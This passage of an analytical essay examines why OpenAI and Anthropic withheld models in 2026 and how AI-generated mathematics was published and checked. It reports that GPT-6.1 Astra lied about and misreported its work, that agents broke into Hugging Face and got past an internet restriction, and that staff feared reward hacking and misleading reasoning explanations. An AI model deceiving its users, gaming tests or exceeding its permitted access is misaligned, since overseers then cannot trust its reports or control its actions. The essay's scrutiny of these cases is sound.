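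Anthropic's April announcement would have made sense whether the company was sincere or wanted attention, because the ability to find a 27-year-old flaw made Mythos Preview both risky and worth paying for. OpenAI's admission had no such appeal, because customers don't want to buy an assistant that lies about its work. A company seeking only to impress people would have kept quiet or blamed the delay on something else, which makes Jain's account easier to believe.

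OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, so a company with no interest in public safety might have cancelled it to avoid refunds and lawsuits. OpenAI also had reasons to be especially careful that month. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI was also about to sell shares, so another accident would have been very expensive.

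Admitting a fault can also earn credit. OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that its tests worked and that it acted on the results, which would help it with senators, judges and investors. Sam Altman had called for slower AI development earlier in September, and the cancellation made him look consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing over caution. When OpenAI paused some training in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The credit was limited, since the headline also implied that OpenAI had lost the standoff.

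The timing was poor for a publicity exercise. The news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome, and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. The admission may also help Florida's attorney general, who can now quote OpenAI's head of safety on the failings of an OpenAI model. On balance, the decision looks like a real response to bad test results, which OpenAI had its own reasons to take seriously.

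### Putting the five questions to both models

Both companies cited safety when they announced their decisions, but neither reason followed from a published rule that outsiders could apply. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written commitments on dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low. This could mean that Anthropic did more than it had promised, but a company free to choose its own standard can also choose one that suits it. Jain spoke of a bar, but neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports a score or says where the bar was.

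OpenAI probably gave up fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. Customers therefore already had several new models to buy. Still, the phrase "didn't quite" suggests that the model failed narrowly, which would have made it more tempting to release than a hopeless one, and OpenAI might have got away with launching it. Anthropic gave up more potential sales but also got more in return, including publicity and a list of organisations asking for access.

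Anthropic's restriction suited the danger from hackers well, because it gave the model to people who could repair flaws and gave them a lead over those who might exploit them. It was less suited to the other danger in the system card, that Mythos Preview might do damage by its own reckless actions, because Anthropic's staff were using the model widely, often with less supervision than they gave earlier ones. OpenAI's measures applied inside the company as well as outside it. It cancelled the release and had also paused training and tool use for its most capable models after one agent got past a restriction on internet access.

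Fable 5's release fits the safety reason. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before selling Mythos-class models, and in June it launched Fable 5 with them. The timing also fits a commercial reason, since GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about six weeks. If competition had been the only concern, Anthropic could have dropped the most annoying safeguards, but it kept them despite customer complaints. On 6 October it opened a tiered programme through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions, as one would expect from a company that wants to sell to them but worries about who else might buy. There is no release of GPT-6.1 Astra to judge. When OpenAI sells a successor, it could show that the fault is gone by publishing results for both models on the same tests.

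Mythos Preview had far better outside checks than GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested it before the announcement, and AISI published its own results, including the unimpressive ones. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has only OpenAI's description of its own tests. The lack of outside checks matters less than it would if OpenAI were praising the model, because few people will suspect a company of inventing defects in its product. But OpenAI could have found worse problems than it described, and only an outside examiner could rule that out.

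### The employees' warning in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, covers the debate inside both companies. More than two dozen sources described a growing gap between what the best models can do and what people can control. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be solved. According to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, the debate also included whether to keep future models for internal use only.

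The sources had two main worries. The first was that companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward without doing what the test was meant to encourage. The second was that the most advanced internal models give misleading explanations of their reasoning, which people had relied on to spot bad behaviour. OpenAI's September announcement makes these claims more credible, because GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same kind of faults.

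Axios's headline described models "too powerful to ever release", which is also good advertising for two companies about to sell shares. The same coverage mentioned their unreleased models' achievements in mathematics. But staff who ask their employer to stop training models are arguing against their own financial interest, especially if they own shares. Some of them also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which is bad publicity for the companies. The sources were anonymous and Axios could not publish the tests they had in mind, so readers can't tell how many employees hold the strongest views.

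An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly, and it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Its spokesperson also said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The essay on delaying public deployment had made the same argument in the summer, partly to criticize Anthropic's handling of Mythos. If Anthropic accepts this argument, it can no longer count the decision not to sell a model as a precaution by itself, and outsiders would need to know how its staff are using the unreleased model.

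As a compromise, the companies were also considering offering the most advanced models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. Outsiders would then see some of a model's output without being able to use its full capabilities.

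## OpenAI's mathematics papers from an unreleased model

Between July 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced six sets of mathematical results from models that the public could not use. The last set contained 722 manuscripts. Publishing results without the model works well in mathematics because readers can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how much help a model had or how often it failed, which customers and investors would need to know to judge the model.

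### From the Olympiad to Astra

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Asher (2025), writing on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, said the model reportedly had no internet access or other tools and about as much time as the pupils, though it was unclear how much computing it used in that time. OpenAI did not plan to release the model in the following months, and the researcher Alexander Wei said it was not ready for consumers, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı* (2025).

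Three months later, OpenAI staff announced a result before checking it. Kevin Weil, a manager, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know the answer, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted their mistake, and most of the posts disappeared. Public access to GPT-5 did not help readers spot the error, because they needed someone who knew the literature.

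In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI attempted this challenge, called First Proof, with a model still in training. OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then five after experts showed that its answer to the second problem was wrong.

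OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" that still included a good deal of help. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it for fuller versions of some proofs after hearing from experts, and passed material between it and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. Without this account, readers of the proofs might have assumed that the model had worked alone.

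In May another unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the result was new. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, with a Lean proof of each. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, read the figure as the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

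The missing number could change the cost considerably. If the model solved nine of every 100 problems, roughly the rate in October's release, and failures cost as much as successes, ten solutions would have taken about 110 attempts. At $200 per attempt, the total would have been $22,000 instead of $2,000.

Astra is the only model in the series with a clear public successor. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of September.

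| Announced | Result | Model | Later released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold-medal score | Experimental reasoning model | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Five of ten First Proof problems | Model still in training | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Unit-distance conjecture disproved | Unreleased model | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Ten research results | Internal version of Astra | Yes, as GPT-6 Astra in September |
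| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Unnamed model, in training since 28 August | Not by late November |
| October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | Apparently the same unnamed model | Not by late November |

OpenAI said in February that it hoped to offer the abilities shown in First Proof in future public models. Customers may therefore be using models derived from the earlier ones without knowing it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

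The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some moment. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that this can happen.

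According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof concerns a fluid under a smooth external force, a case the institute's wording allows. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents (programs that work on a task by themselves), which reached a solution in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize.

OpenAI announced the proof to reporters on a press call. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with the approach of two mathematicians who had already published Lean proofs of their own work. OpenAI's paper and Lean code have the same date as the article, so specialists did not have to wait long. But journalists heard of the result before specialists could examine it, as they had with GPT-2.

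The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Willison (2026) summarises Buckmaster's statement in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. After hearing that a rumour of the breakthrough had reached OpenAI, they contacted the company and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach.

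Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after receiving information about their work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and was told that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, OpenAI said that neither its agents nor its researchers had seen the pair's work before the pair published it, and that it had not accessed any particular user's data to solve the problem. The company did not rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models.

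The two sides agree about the order of events but disagree about whether OpenAI had anything more than a rumour. OpenAI wrote that rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved inspired it to try its new model on all the open ones. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth the cost of running thousands of agents. The dated prompts and training data records might settle whether OpenAI had more, and it could show them in confidence to an examiner both sides trust. The published proof can't settle this, since two teams can reach similar arguments independently.

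OpenAI offered to publish at the same time as the pair, to wait for Buckmaster to publish first, or to have him write a paper about OpenAI's result. Waiting would have been a concession, since researchers who publish second usually lose some credit. But OpenAI refused to have Alpöge as a co-author because his employer was a competitor. It did not give commercial rivalry as a reason for withholding the model.

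### The October manuscripts

On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI didn't say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. For the next two weeks, anyone working on an open problem couldn't tell whether OpenAI had already solved it.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a group can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published about nine groups for every 100 problems attempted. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result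 came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The Navier–Stokes effort had used a swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

Nine in 100 is only a rough success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The model may therefore have solved lesser problems that OpenAI left out, but some of the published proofs may be wrong.

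OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This figure excludes problems the model failed to solve. If the model also spent three hours on each of those, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for every group OpenAI published.

### Errors and checks

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check a proof written in Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the basic axioms of logic, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the manuscript claims to prove, and judge whether it is new or interesting.

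On 11 October, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. If each group has one main result, about 156 results had Lean versions and about 216 were left for human readers to check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the sign error in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both accounts could be right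 if OpenAI and the experts found the error separately.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people could have read the others in a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only one had a Lean proof.

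Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if only 5% of the 216 unverified results were wrong, a mathematician who relied on five of them would have nearly a one in four chance of relying on at least one false result.

The quality of the writing also affects how quickly people can check the proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had.

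It is unclear how much of the backlog was left by December. On 29 November, Infobae gave the proportion with Lean proofs as 42%, but this was the October figure. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as they became available.

### What the proofs leave out

The manuscripts do not show how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. They suspected that the model had generated some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. A model that can generate good problems would be impressive, but its success rate on them would reveal less about how well it would solve other people's problems.

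OpenAI's account of how little help the model had is also hard to confirm. OpenAI acknowledged that work on two results, including one about the Riemann zeta function, departed from the fixed procedure. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, though Thezvi quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to solve a problem even if it was "open".

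Even if OpenAI published every prompt, readers would still have to trust that it had left nothing out. Outsiders could learn more by setting the problems themselves, and First Proof came close to this. Because other people had chosen its ten problems, everyone could see that OpenAI's model had failed on several of them, even though nobody outside OpenAI could run it.

A larger test could check the October success rate too. Suppose independent mathematicians gave the model 100 new problems, as difficult as the 4,000, and it solved nine. A model that solves only 3% of such problems on average would solve nine or more about once in 300 tests. OpenAI would not have to release the model, but the mathematicians would need a way to make sure no person helped it.

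### The advisory group's recommendations

The October release was also OpenAI's first chance to follow the advice of a new group of mathematicians. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter warning that AI companies' goals had diverged from those of mathematicians. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 people signed the letter. OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead.

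The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. AI companies do not pay the members. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. Inc. Russia reports that the group will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue its internal mathematical research.

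AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and recommended how those that continued should publish results that nobody yet understood. OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
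|---|---|
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Reportedly did not publish them |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of 372 groups |
| State the time and cost of each result | Published computing estimates, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Write proofs in Lean as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of main results |
| Report failures and explain how it chose the problems | Gave the total attempted, but not a list of the failures |
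| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, while looking for a community-run alternative |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without giving dates |

OpenAI could have named the model, released the prompts and listed the failed problems in an afternoon. It could not have written several hundred Lean proofs in a week, and a suitable repository may not have existed. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had not solved, because "that is how open science works". The list would also help mathematicians see which problems were still worth their time.

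OpenAI said it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases. AGMAI did not endorse the results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process in which people would still need time to understand the work.

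### Why OpenAI kept the model

OpenAI has not given a specific public reason for withholding the model. On 21 September it wrote that new mathematics might have many applications, so the "responsible development and deployment" of these abilities mattered beyond mathematics. In October it said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. As far as public reports show, it has not named a particular danger or said that cost or competition influenced the decision.

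The word "responsible" suggests a concern about safety, and at least one danger is plausible. Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Willison noted that, a few days before OpenAI's August results, Anthropic had reported using Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography. A model that can solve hundreds of open problems might find more weaknesses. OpenAI may have had this danger in mind, but it didn't say so, although it easily could have.

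OpenAI may also have worried about the model's behaviour, as it did about GPT-6.1 Astra's. Since OpenAI has not named the mathematics model, outsiders cannot tell whether the two models are related or share the same faults.

OpenAI may also have had ordinary reasons for not releasing the model. It had begun training the model only on 28 August, and companies usually need time to turn a new model into a product. The model may also be expensive to run. These explanations could all be true, and OpenAI may not have decided when to release the model.

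### Publicity and early publication

Mathematicians had criticised AI companies' announcements months before the October release. In June more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It also criticised companies for publishing "on market timelines" instead of waiting for human review. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write it, told AFP that AI companies were using mathematics to attract investment, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

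OpenAI's conduct in September fits the complaint. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it held a press call about Navier–Stokes and claimed more than 100 other solutions without identifying them. In October, Sam Altman introduced the manuscripts on X, writing "We are entering a new era of discovery now". The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

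Publicity may also explain why OpenAI tests its models on famous problems before releasing them. A proof shows investors and possible recruits that the company has something better than its current products, and it attracts attention even if the public can't use the model. A few days earlier, according to ETV Bharat, Meta had announced that its Muse Spark AI, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. Meta's papers give people a better idea of what they could do with the product.

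One good reason to publish early is that mathematicians can build on a proof immediately, even if they can't use the model. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that had developed ideas from the unit-distance result, including one that disproved another conjecture. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the October release had begun a new era for mathematics. AGMAI also asked companies to publish significant results as soon as possible, so OpenAI would have drawn criticism for keeping the 722 manuscripts private until somebody had checked them all.

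Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. This would have avoided the withdrawals, but people would have kept working on more than 200 other problems that OpenAI believed it had solved. A better compromise would have been to publish the verified proofs, name the other problems, and share the remaining manuscripts with mathematicians who asked for them. OpenAI clearly warned that some of the unverified results might contain errors, and it withdrew the faulty manuscripts within a day. The October release was much more useful to mathematicians than the September claim.

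### Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In August Anthropic had also announced mathematical results from an unreleased Claude model. The model spent about a day and a half on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It divided the work among 60 agents, which tried 650 ideas, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. The zeros of the zeta function are the points where it equals zero, and the hypothesis says that all the important ones lie on a single line. The agents did not prove this, but they found new results about the zeros.

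On 20 November Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician in the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. Unlike OpenAI in October, he published only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, and no readable paper. He had tried to produce an ordinary written version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

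People who use and maintain Lean confirmed the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints a joint statement in which the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland also checked the proof on his own computer, and none of these checks required access to Claude.

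On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. The checked code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, though not every extension mathematicians have proposed.

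Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft explanation to help others follow the methods. Until mathematicians can follow them, they have very good evidence that the hypothesis is true but little understanding of why.

If the proof holds, OpenAI's best-known October result must also be true, because the Riemann hypothesis implies it. That result states that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. OpenAI's own argument for it could still contain a mistake.

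It isn't clear that Anthropic withheld the model behind the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge used. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Nobody else can confirm how they divided the work without seeing their records. If the model was already on sale, other mathematicians can at least test whether it does similar work for them.

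The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In his note Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the "obvious cynical view" of it was false. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "a constraint to respect". When he finished the proof late on 15 November, he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about announcing it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

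The proof would have been more useful for selling Anthropic's shares before trading began, so the delay supports Alpöge's account. The constraint he mentions may have been a rule on what companies can announce during a share sale. The proof could still have helped the price on 20 November, when the shares were falling towards their original $83. But Anthropic declined to comment, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*, and a company running a publicity campaign would normally have commented.

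### Applying the five questions to OpenAI's model

OpenAI mentioned responsible deployment before it published the manuscripts, so it did not invent that reason in response to complaints about them. But the reason is too vague to test, because it would fit both a model that could break encryption and an ordinary product that wasn't ready.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI has lost by withholding the model. A delay of a month or two costs little if engineers need the time anyway. But Infobae still described the model as unreleased on 29 November, three months after training began. A longer delay means more lost sales, but also more time in which only OpenAI can use the model on open problems. This makes the incentive to write serial papers unusually strong, since a single private model has already produced hundreds, and other mathematicians will find fewer easy problems left when they get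 access. However, OpenAI published its results together, under an open licence. A team trying to make the most of a private resource would probably have released them more slowly.

If the model posed a danger such as codebreaking, keeping it private would be reasonable. Leaving out its name, the problems it failed to solve and most of the reasoning would do little to prevent misuse. There is a commercial reason to withhold the prompts, since they could help competitors get better results from their own models.

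The releases so far reveal little about safety. OpenAI published the August results about a month before it launched Astra, when publicity would have been valuable, but companies also test a new model most thoroughly at that stage. It released the October manuscripts after two weeks of complaints and a week after a set of recommendations, which shows that OpenAI responds to pressure about its papers. It has not said what would have to change before it releases the model.

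Outsiders have checked the proofs more thoroughly than they checked the claims in most of the earlier cases, because Lean lets anyone repeat the check. No outsider has published an assessment of the model's dangers. AGMAI cannot provide one, since its members advise on how to publish mathematics and have no authority over what OpenAI does with the model.
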